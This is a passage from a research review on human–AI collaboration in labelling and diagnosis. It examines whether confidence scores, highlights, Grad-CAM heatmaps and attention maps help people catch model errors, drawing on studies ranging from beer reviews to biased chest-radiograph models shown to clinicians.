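*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) makes the most direct comparison of confidence scores and explanations. The researchers had noticed that when explanations raised people's accuracy in earlier experiments, the models were far more accurate than the people. An explanation that merely persuaded everyone to agree with the model would have looked like a success. They therefore used models about as accurate as the people.

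The experimenters recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, some of whom failed a screening test, and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Each participant labeled 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In pilots, unassisted people got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the exam questions right. The model got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions right. Its confidence scores on the reviews were poorly calibrated at first, so the experimenters corrected them with isotonic regression.

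One group worked alone. Another saw the model's answer and its confidence, and the rest saw an explanation as well:

- Some saw highlights on the words that counted most towards the proposed label.
- Some saw highlights for both labels in different colours, so that a review labelled positive would also show its most negative words.
- Some saw adaptive explanations, which highlighted words for the proposed label when confidence was high and for both labels when it was low.

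LIME, a standard post-hoc method, generated the highlights. In an additional version of the adaptive explanations, a person selected the most convincing phrases. A person also wrote the short explanations for the exam questions, because no automatic method produced reasonable ones.

Participants saw the model's answer from the start, as in ordinary pre-annotation. After every item they learned whether they were right, which annotators rarely do, and they earned a bonus for each correct answer. They could earn an extra bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, but not by simply copying the model.

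People who saw the model's label and its confidence score did better on all three tasks than people working alone or the model alone. On the beer reviews, they scored 89%, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the model. No type of explanation significantly improved on the confidence score on any task. People shown highlights for the proposed label scored 88% on the beer reviews, and hand-picked highlights did no better than automatic ones.

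On the beer reviews and exam questions, explaining only the proposed answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The beer reviews had only two possible labels, so a wrong answer on a review the model had mislabelled left the model's error in place. Lower accuracy on those reviews therefore means more undercorrection. The overall scores don't show this shift because gains on correct labels can offset losses on wrong ones. For example, if 42 proposed labels are right and 8 are wrong, accepting one more of each leaves accuracy unchanged but raises undercorrection by 12.5 percentage points.

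On the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the proposed label raised accuracy on the model's errors by 5% compared with showing confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the model less. Of the book participants whose comments they analysed, 30% said they mostly ignored the model. The significance tests cover overall accuracy, not accuracy on the model's errors alone, so the direction of the effect on errors is less certain than the absence of an overall benefit.

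Highlighting words for both labels made people less likely to accept the model's answer, and the adaptive version limited this effect to labels the model was uncertain about. The adaptive version still didn't raise accuracy significantly. People who doubt a label also have to work out the right answer, and doubting only the uncertain labels doesn't help them catch errors the model made with confidence.

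The model made few high-confidence errors on the product reviews. The experimenters split each set of reviews at the model's median confidence to decide which kind of adaptive explanation to show. In each set, the less confident half happened to contain seven of the eight wrong labels. Checking only that half would have exposed nearly all the errors, although 50 hand-selected, unambiguous reviews are an easy test.

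On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the adaptive explanations with hand-picked highlights called the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Of the 90 people who said in their comments that they used the confidence score, about a quarter described a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%, above which they tended to accept the model's answer. This is sensible if the model is calibrated, but it means they also tended to accept wrong answers when the model's confidence was above their cut-off.

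The experiment shows that explanations added little when people already saw the model's answer and a confidence score. It doesn't show how much the score itself contributed, because no group saw the answer without the score.

### Does showing confidence help?

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared confidence scores with explanations in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Seventy-two crowdworkers read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant answered alone, saw some information from a model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half were told how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The confidence scores were well calibrated, and the experimenters selected equal numbers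 of cases from each confidence band between 50% and 100%.

When participants could not see the model's confidence score, they chose its answer about equally often whether its confidence was close to 100% or close to chance. When they could see the score, they chose the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%. The score helped them judge when to trust the model, but their final answers were no more accurate.

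The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Someone who distrusted a 55% prediction therefore had no better answer to replace it with. This matters for any project that sends uncertain labels to review. In the invented project above, 120 of the 200 labels with 60% confidence are right. A specialist who gets 90% of those items right would raise that to 180, but an annotator who gets 60% right would read all 200 and still leave the total at 120.

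People may also ignore the score, as the clinicians in Levy and colleagues' labelling experiment seem to have ignored their confidence flags. Participants in the income study may have given the score more attention because they saw one on every case, had 20 practice cases with feedback, and had a small payment at stake on each answer. If a project uses confidence scores to select labels for review, annotators don't need to notice the scores.

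Zhang and colleagues also tested an explanation, a bar chart of how much each fact pushed the prediction up or down. They had hoped people would be able to recognize an uncertain prediction because no bar would stand out. The chart did not affect when people chose the model's answer, and accuracy, if anything, fell slightly. Only nine people saw the chart, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

### Explanations that a person can check

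In the income task, eight facts about a person don't determine what the person earns, so even a careful reading of the chart can't show that a prediction is wrong. Almost any other explanation would have the same problem. Fok and Weld think useful explanations let a person verify an answer, so they would expect the chart to help little.

The paper compares useful explanations to a class of computer science problems whose solutions may take a very long time to find but are quick to check. For example, it can be hard to colour a large network with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour, but anyone can check a finished colouring one connection at a time.

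Whether highlights offer such a check depends on the question. If a model answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopaedia, an annotator can verify the answer by reading one sentence. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the annotator still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

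Explanations can also help by showing that a model's reason is absurd, as when it diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom works in practice, because models often make mistakes for believable reasons and sometimes reach the right answer for bad reasons.

In a variation on their maze example, the question is which of three exits is nearest. They conjecture that a path to the proposed exit wouldn't answer it, but paths to all three would. Many labels involve the same kind of comparison, including the neighbouring BI-RADS categories that misled radiologists in the mammogram experiments. Evidence that fits the proposed category may fit the next one just as well, so the annotator needs to see the case for both.

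### Mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the answer unchecked when the effort outweighs the benefit. They tested this with 731 crowdworkers, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time.

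In the first study, some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Drawing the path made no clear difference to over-reliance on small or medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest ones (50 by 50), where following a line is much quicker than searching the maze. A second study replaced the line with written directions ("left, left, up"), which contain the same information but are tedious to trace. These did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation.

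Two further designs made errors more conspicuous. In one, the line stopped where it hit a wall, and in the other, it turned blue from that point on. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw it, with about three wrong answers each. The design also assumes that software can already find the error, which is the hard part. Software that can detect where a line crosses a wall could reject the answer without asking anyone. Labelling tools can detect errors that break a formal rule, such as a date in the wrong format, but they can't detect a missed fracture this way.

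Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correctly solved maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Beck and colleagues found no effect from their bonus, but they paid it only to the most accurate tenth of annotators, so extra care on any one table was unlikely to earn an annotator anything.

These studies are good evidence that the effort of checking affects whether people check, because the experimenters varied that effort deliberately, whereas Fok and Weld sorted finished experiments. But in the maze studies, every right answer came with a valid path and every wrong one with a path through a wall. Real explanations seldom separate right answers from wrong ones so clearly. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that few existing methods take much less work to check than doing the task by hand, and that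 "maybe we need to build some."

An experiment closer to labelling found nearly the reverse pattern. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024), Zhang, Buchner and colleagues asked 200 people to assign one of five professions to short biographies, with or without highlights on the words that had influenced the model. They measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed when labelling it without help. Highlights reduced over-reliance on the model for easy biographies. This benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder, and the highlights may have made over-reliance worse for the hardest ones.

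The two results are compatible if we distinguish two kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes effort to solve, but it has one answer that anyone can confirm. A biography that could describe either a professor or a physician is easy to read but hard to label, because both occupations are plausible. Highlighted words can show that the model relied on something irrelevant, but only to a reader who already has a good idea of the answer. Hard labelling decisions, such as those about ambiguous radiographs, are often of this second kind.

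### Legal claims and contracts

Explanations seem well suited to checking a claim against a contract, since the contract is long and a highlight could take the reader straight to the relevant clause. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) gave people with degrees in law or administration a confidentiality agreement and a statement about it. Participants had up to seven minutes to decide whether the agreement supported the statement, contradicted it or did not discuss it. A model proposed one of these three labels.

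Participants could see the model's label and confidence in every condition, but in the first three they had to ask for them, after a short delay. About 35 to 40 people took part in each condition, and each person answered up to six items.

| Condition | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| Plus an "I don't know" option and an assigned role as a legal assistant | 77.3% | 14.3% |
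| Plus feedback after each answer | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| Feedback and highlighted words | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Feedback and influential training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% |

People shown either kind of explanation did slightly better when the model was right, and worse when it was wrong, than people given feedback alone. This resembles the beer review results, but the figures in the last column are fragile. The five conditions produced 1,108 answers in total and the model was right nearly 90% of the time, so each of those figures is based on roughly 25 wrong labels. The drop from 26.9% to 14.8% is a difference of about three answers.

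Participants answered once before seeing highlights, so the experimenters could also count changed answers. Highlights led people to correct 11 wrong answers where the model was right. They also led people to abandon 18 right answers, 15 of which the model had agreed with. These counts exclude items that the participant and the model both got wrong at first.

People working with the model scored well below the model alone in every condition. When a person and the model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer at least 80% of the time. Over-reliance probably doesn't explain all of this agreement. In the conditions where participants had to ask for the model's label, they asked for it on only a little over half of the items, so they may have made some of the same mistakes independently.

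Fok and Weld's theory can account for the lack of benefit. The highlights marked words that had influenced the model, which are not necessarily words that prove the label. No highlight can show that an agreement never discusses something, because confirming this requires reading the whole agreement. The theory would be better supported if somebody had measured beforehand how much work the highlights saved. A contract clause resembles the sentence about Einstein's birthplace, so one could just as easily have used the theory to predict that the highlights would help.

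Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues see more promise in sending experts only the labels that are probably wrong. They estimate that a perfect selection would cut the experts' work on 2,091 items from 123 hours to 14. They could not use confidence scores to make that selection, because they found no correlation between confidence and whether a label was right, even after recalibrating the scores by temperature scaling. Language models that they trained or prompted to pick out the errors found at most 30% of them. These models found fewer when the highlighted words were added to the input, which suggests that the highlights gave models, as well as people, little usable information about errors.

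They then gave experts only items that the model had got wrong, with a warning that its label was probably mistaken. Many participants noted that the highlights marked the right passage even though the label was wrong. Such highlights help a reader find the evidence, but they can also make a wrong label look well supported. The experts' scores were very low, and several of them disputed the reference labels. One of the researchers re-examined 29 of these items and changed 11 of the reference labels. The researcher changed a label only when agreeing with the participant's reasoning, which favours the participants, but even half as many mistakes would matter. Reference labels are most likely to be wrong on items where the model disagrees with them. When the reference label is wrong, an experiment on undercorrection counts an annotator who rightly keeps the model's label as having missed an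 error.

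## Chest radiographs: heatmaps shown with a biased model's diagnosis

Highlighting words did little to help readers of contracts and product reviews find wrong labels. Heatmaps over medical images might do better, because doctors know where in the body to look for a disease. If a model diagnoses pneumonia and the heatmap highlights the collarbones, a doctor can see that something is wrong. A large experiment with hospital clinicians tested whether such heatmaps protect people from a biased model's mistakes. The clinicians were making diagnoses rather than labelling a dataset, but they saw a model's suggestions while judging radiographs, much as annotators see proposed labels. What they could have learned from the heatmaps depends on how the software draws them.

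### How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap

The clinicians' heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter responds to some pattern, and its responses form a grid, called a feature map, that shows roughly where the pattern occurs in the image. Filters in the last of these layers tend to respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects. The rest of the network combines the feature maps into a score for each label.

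To explain one label, say pneumonia, Grad-CAM takes four steps:

1. For every cell of every feature map, it computes the gradient, which is how fast the pneumonia score would rise if the response in that cell rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients within each map, which gives the map a single weight.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results together.
4. It sets negative values to zero, stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

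As a formula, with Z for the number of cells in a map and ReLU for the operation that sets negative values to zero:

weight of map k = (1/Z) × sum over cells of ∂(label score) / ∂(response of map k in the cell)

heatmap = ReLU(sum over maps of weight of map k × map k)

An invented network has two feature maps of four cells each. The gradients for map 1 are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, which average to a weight of 0.5. The gradients for map 2 are −0.5, −1.5, −1 and −1, which average to a weight of −1.

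| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 1 × map 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Only the top right lights up. The top left, which holds the strongest evidence against pneumonia, is left as blank as the bottom left, which holds nothing of interest. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values to mark only what supports the label. Without this step, the maps sometimes lit up other objects as well. An annotator checking a wrong label might well prefer to see the evidence against it. They also propose a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to mark the regions that count against the label, but the clinicians did not see that version.

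The grid is also coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used. On a chest image 35 cm wide, each cell would be about 2.5 cm across, so a small nodule and the rib crossing it would share a cell. The smooth colours on the screen come from interpolating between cells.

### Where, but not what or why

A heatmap shows which parts of an image supported the model's label. It doesn't show which property of those parts mattered, or why that property should count towards the diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues make the same point with a photograph of a cat. Grad-CAM easily locates the cat, but the heatmap doesn't show why the network predicted "tiger cat" rather than some other kind. They tried to address this by multiplying the heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a method that draws fine detail, and the combined image showed the cat's stripes and pointed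 ears.

The gap matters more on a radiograph. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and earlier research has shown that drains affect how models classify images for this condition. A highlight over the upper chest might mean that the model is responding to the edge of the collapsed lung or to the drain. Both lie where a radiologist would expect a highlight, so it looks plausible either way. Diagnosis matters most for untreated patients, who have no drain.

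Heatmaps can still expose a bad model when it relies on an irrelevant cue in an unexpected part of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using images from a search engine, and it scored 82% on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, the score rose to 90%. The heatmaps helped developers who could inspect many images, form a hypothesis and retrain the network, whereas an annotator has to decide on one label for one image.

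In the same paper, Selvaraju and colleagues examined photographs that a network had misclassified and found that the visualisations made the mistakes look reasonable. They present this as a strength because it shows that the network doesn't fail at random, which a developer would want to know. But an annotator who sees a sensible justification for a wrong label has less reason to change it.

They also ran an early test of trust, in which 54 crowdworkers compared visualisations from two networks and rated which seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. The crowdworkers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 points with the combined visualisation and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation alone. But the test used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong label.

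### Attention maps

Grad-CAM analyses a network from outside, after it has produced its output. An attention map displays numbers that the model itself used along the way. In the text classifiers that Jain and Wallace studied in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), the network first turns each word into a list of numbers. It then scores the words, and softmax converts the scores into weights. The final layer computes the label from a weighted sum:

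summary of the text = sum over words of weight of the word × numbers for the word

The display colours each word by its weight. These classifiers compute the weights before any label, so the weights can't separate evidence for "positive" from evidence for "negative", whereas Grad-CAM produces a different map for each label. The network's numbers for a word also reflect the words around it, so a large weight on one word may be due to its neighbours. Transformers repeat the weighting many times in many layers, so the display's designer has to choose which weights to show or how to combine them.

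Jain and Wallace argue that if attention explains a prediction, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They found that neither held consistently. They compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradients, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.37 on film reviews, about 0.1 on news posts about hockey and baseball, and around 0.4 on hospital notes that the network classified by whether the patient had diabetes.

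Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the original attention map highlighted "waste", which seems to explain the prediction. They constructed another set of weights that highlighted "was", and the network's output stayed the same. Someone shown the second map would have drawn a different conclusion about why the network rated the review as negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

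Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. Jain and Wallace changed the weights while holding everything else in the trained network fixed, but the weights and the rest of the network developed together during training. The reply proposes four tests:

- Give every word the same weight, to see whether attention matters for the task at all.
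- Train the model several times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Freeze the weights and use them in another model, to see whether they carry useful information.
- Train a complete model to reach the same predictions with different attention.

Alternative weights existed but did poorly on the test with frozen weights, which suggests that the original weights had captured something about the task that the alternatives had not. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the earlier results don't disprove that attention is useful as an explanation, which is a weaker claim than saying that attention does explain.

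Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be the only possible one. Jain and Wallace think it is misleading to tell a reader that "waste" produced the label if "was" could have done so equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter would accept one plausible explanation among several. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which words mattered should use methods designed to measure that, rather than attention, which was not.

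An attention map may contain real information about the model, but for annotators a highlighted word seems to be only weak evidence that the word decided the label. Both sides tested recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind current language models, and neither side measured whether the maps look different when the label is wrong.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple minimum test of whether a heatmap is faithful, which works even when nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like. A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change a faithful heatmap. The researchers randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after.

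Grad-CAM's maps and plain gradient maps changed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network the researchers destroyed, and so did those from its combination with Grad-CAM, which had shown the cat's stripes so clearly. The failing methods produced pictures much like those of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any model. Outlines look convincing because people expect the evidence for a cat to lie along its outline.

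In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network had learned nothing general about what the images show, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, but passing rules out only the worst failure. A method can respond to a network's weights and still misidentify what determined a particular output. Grad-CAM's results were also weaker on one measure of visual similarity, where its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

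Later work has made the tests look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. If an image contains a single object on an empty background, a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) did find that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. The test remains a reasonable way to discard a method, though not to certify one, and researchers still use it, for instance on a new kind of image transformer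 in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Planting a false clue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, came closer to what a reviewer needs. They trained networks to estimate age groups from hand radiographs and added a hospital's text tag to every training image of a child before puberty. The networks learned to rely on the tag, so adding it to an older patient's image nearly always changed their answer to "pre-puberty". The researchers also trained networks that relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background, and normal networks for comparison. They did the same with knee radiographs and photographs of dogs.

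The study tested four heatmap methods, though not Grad-CAM. When an image contained the tag, the biased network's heatmaps highlighted it, but the normal network's heatmaps tended to highlight it too, even though that network ignored the tag. A reviewer therefore could not conclude from a highlighted tag that the network relied on it. On images without the tag, the heatmaps showed no sign of the problem. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

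Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some knew which false clues to look for. For a biased classifier, the median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Not told about false clues | Told about false clues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
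| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been told what to look for, since none led them to reject the classifier. But every explanation lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so the explanations seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful without making them confident enough to reject it. Even among participants who knew about the clues, only those shown scores for named concepts rejected the biased classifier.

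*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism about explanations. It uses a different measure of how well explanations distinguish biased from normal networks, and argues that some methods can reveal a false clue nobody knew about. Both conclusions may hold, but the results with human participants are more relevant to someone reviewing labels by eye.

These false clues were artificial, but real chest models also use information from outside the lungs. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on part of a set of 93,203 chest radiographs. Some were given only images in which a black rectangle covered the lungs. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random image with the disease higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. With the lungs covered, the classifiers still reached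 at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple calculation from the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam.

Classifiers trained on complete images even did better when the researchers removed the lungs than when they removed everything else. Bias may not explain all of this, because signs of certain diseases lie beside the lungs, and cutting along the lungs' edges may itself cause errors. Still, a reviewer would want to question the labels proposed by a model that can detect pneumonia in images without lungs.

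### A pneumonia model that looked at bones

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan deliberately built a model of this kind and showed its heatmaps to clinicians. The experiment, published in 2023, involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be a cause.

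According to The Hospitalist, a news site for hospital doctors, clinicians saw the first two of the nine cases without AI, to measure their accuracy on their own. The next six cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

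The predictions were scores from 0 to 100 for each disease. According to BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, a Grad-CAM heatmap appeared only when a score was above 50. If the experiment had included a model that missed disease by giving it a low score, there would have been no heatmap to inspect for those errors, as with the unmarked terms in the clinical notes that Levy and colleagues studied.

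Each clinician met one of three biases, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the same registration describes:

| Disease | The biased model gave a high score whenever |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | the patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | the patient's body mass index was 30 or higher |
| COPD | the researchers had applied a certain filter to the radiograph |

Predictions for the other two diseases came from the standard model. The first two biases resemble mistakes a real model could learn from its training data, since older people get pneumonia more often.

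In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the standard model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia covers a clinically relevant part of the lung. The biased model had learned to predict age instead of pneumonia, and its heatmap marks features outside the lungs, such as bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the problem obvious and expected the clinicians to notice it and disregard the predictions.

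Alone, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The model's predictions changed this as follows:

| Predictions | Heatmap | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Resulting accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased | No | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

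With biased predictions, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, based on unrounded figures. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

This result doesn't settle whether heatmaps help clinicians catch a biased model, although news reports took it to mean that explanations don't help. The interval is compatible with heatmaps recovering 7.2 of the 11.3 lost points, but also with their making accuracy worse. In a project with 1,000 such judgements, that range runs from 72 fewer mistakes to 27 more. The experiment does show that heatmaps were not a sufficient safeguard, because clinicians who had them were still clearly less accurate than they had been with no AI.

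The gains seen with heatmaps are another reason to doubt that the clinicians used them to detect the bias. Heatmaps were associated with a gain of about 1.5 points when the predictions were standard and 2.3 points when they were biased. If the clinicians had recognised the highlighted bones as a warning, the gain should have been much larger with biased predictions. The gains seem more likely to reflect a small general benefit, or chance.

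We can't calculate the rate of undercorrection from the accuracy figures, because a biased prediction can be correct. For example, a model that always predicts pneumonia in patients over 80 is right about those who have it. Most of the loss in accuracy was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom the clinicians correctly judged not to have it. This fits the bias the researchers built in, which produced false alarms but no missed cases.

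### Why the clue didn't help more

These heatmaps carried useful information, in the terms of the first section. They looked different when the model was untrustworthy, and anyone who knew that pneumonia affects the lungs could see the difference. But to benefit, the clinicians had to look at the heatmap, understand that it showed what the model had relied on, infer that the prediction was worthless, and then make the diagnosis themselves.

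The second and third steps may have been the hardest. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased. Someone who believes the model is sound might take a highlight on the spine as a subtle sign that the model has learned to detect, or as a flaw in the picture. The researchers suggest that more training or a written description might help. A description such as "This score is based on bone density" would be less ambiguous than a yellow patch.

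Even a clinician who took every step could at best have matched the accuracy of clinicians working alone, about 73%. The right response is to ignore the prediction, because the explanation would look just as absurd for an 85-year-old with pneumonia as for one without. The same was true of the epilepsy model that relied on the weekday. Rejecting a diagnosis because its explanation looks absurd would also be a mistake, and readers of breast ultrasound have rejected correct diagnoses because of a heatmap.

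The experiment's participants and format limit what it implies for labelling. The participants had a median age of 34 and were not radiologists. They answered an online survey that included only three cases with biased predictions. An annotator who works through hundreds of images with the same model might notice that its heatmaps repeatedly highlight the collarbones, or might equally stop looking at the heatmaps after a while.

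Radiologists did better with explanations on a narrower task in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, where they looked for lung lesions in 50 chest radiographs. Those who saw an AI's predictions with explanations reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only predictions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased images that readers detect and the share of healthy images that they clear. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased images, so the whole gain must have come from the healthy ones. The group with explanations would have cleared about 77% of those, compared with 68% for the other group.

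When a heatmap marks a lesion, a radiologist can look at the spot and see whether anything is there, which is the kind of check Fok and Weld mean. But a reader can learn nothing about the lungs from age-related bone density. Similarly, *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports from interviews that one kind of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions but not the reasoning the system used to assign a cancer stage.

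### Boxes compared with example images

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for AI diagnoses of chest radiographs in an experiment published in 2024. Their procedure was unusually close to pre-annotation. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight radiographs. They first looked at each image without help. A simulated AI then suggested a diagnosis, which they could accept, edit or discard. The suggestion was right in six of the eight cases.

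Physicians in half of the conditions saw a box drawn around the part of the image that supported the diagnosis. The other physicians saw a typical radiograph of the suggested disease next to the patient's own. Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, so the experiment tested well-made ones rather than the output of a method like Grad-CAM.

| Explanation | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Average time spent on the advice |
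|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the image | 92.8% | 23.6% | about 19 seconds |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% | about 23 seconds |

Boxes clearly helped when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy with boxes and with examples did not differ significantly, but there were only 429 answers to compare, so a difference of several points in either direction remains possible. If three of every four suggestions were right, physicians would score about 75.5% overall with boxes and about 70.5% with examples, while accepting every suggestion unread would score 75%. A project that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the boxes.

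When the suggestion was wrong, about three quarters of the physicians' final diagnoses were wrong too, whichever explanation they saw. Some would have been wrong without any advice. The experiment had no group that worked alone or saw suggestions without explanations, so it doesn't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

Some errors were much easier to catch than others. About half of the physicians still reached the right diagnosis when the AI proposed congested veins for a patient with pneumonia, compared with 14% when it proposed a lung nodule for a patient with a broken rib. The fracture was hard to see anyway, since only 54% identified it even when the AI correctly suggested it.

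Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly physicians came to agree with the advice, which they treat as a sign of accepting it without checking. Physicians agreed faster when shown boxes, whether the suggestion was right or wrong, perhaps because a box directs attention to one area of the radiograph and there is usually something to see there. Accepting advice without checking would explain both the speed and the gain in accuracy on correct suggestions. It is also a reason to worry about wrong suggestions, although the drop in accuracy on those was too small to establish.

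Unexpectedly, when the suggestion was right, boxes were better than examples for non-radiologists only if the AI showed high confidence, and for radiologists only if it showed low confidence. The boxes were also drawn more tightly at high confidence, so the effect of the displayed confidence can't be separated from that of the box's precision. These results are for correct suggestions, so they don't show how to expose incorrect ones.

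### What regulators expect of a human reviewer

Regulators rely on human review of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, but the agency also asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, as the University of Michigan notes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Neither text requires heatmaps, and the Michigan experiment suggests that adding one would not be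 enough to meet the purpose of either. The clinicians could see the basis for the prediction and could reject it, but they still did worse than they had alone. These rules mainly concern systems in use, not dataset labelling, although Article 10 of the AI Act covers how providers of high-risk systems prepare and label their training data.

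## Knee radiographs: non-experts labelling with a heatmap and a confidence score

Radiologists' time is scarce, so some projects give medical images to annotators without medical training and support them with a model's suggestions and explanations. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested this arrangement in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. Unlike the chest radiograph experiments, their study was about labelling. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students decided whether each of 50 knee radiographs showed osteoarthritis, a degenerative joint disease. Each student labelled the set twice, 28 days apart, once alone and once with help from a classifier, in random order.

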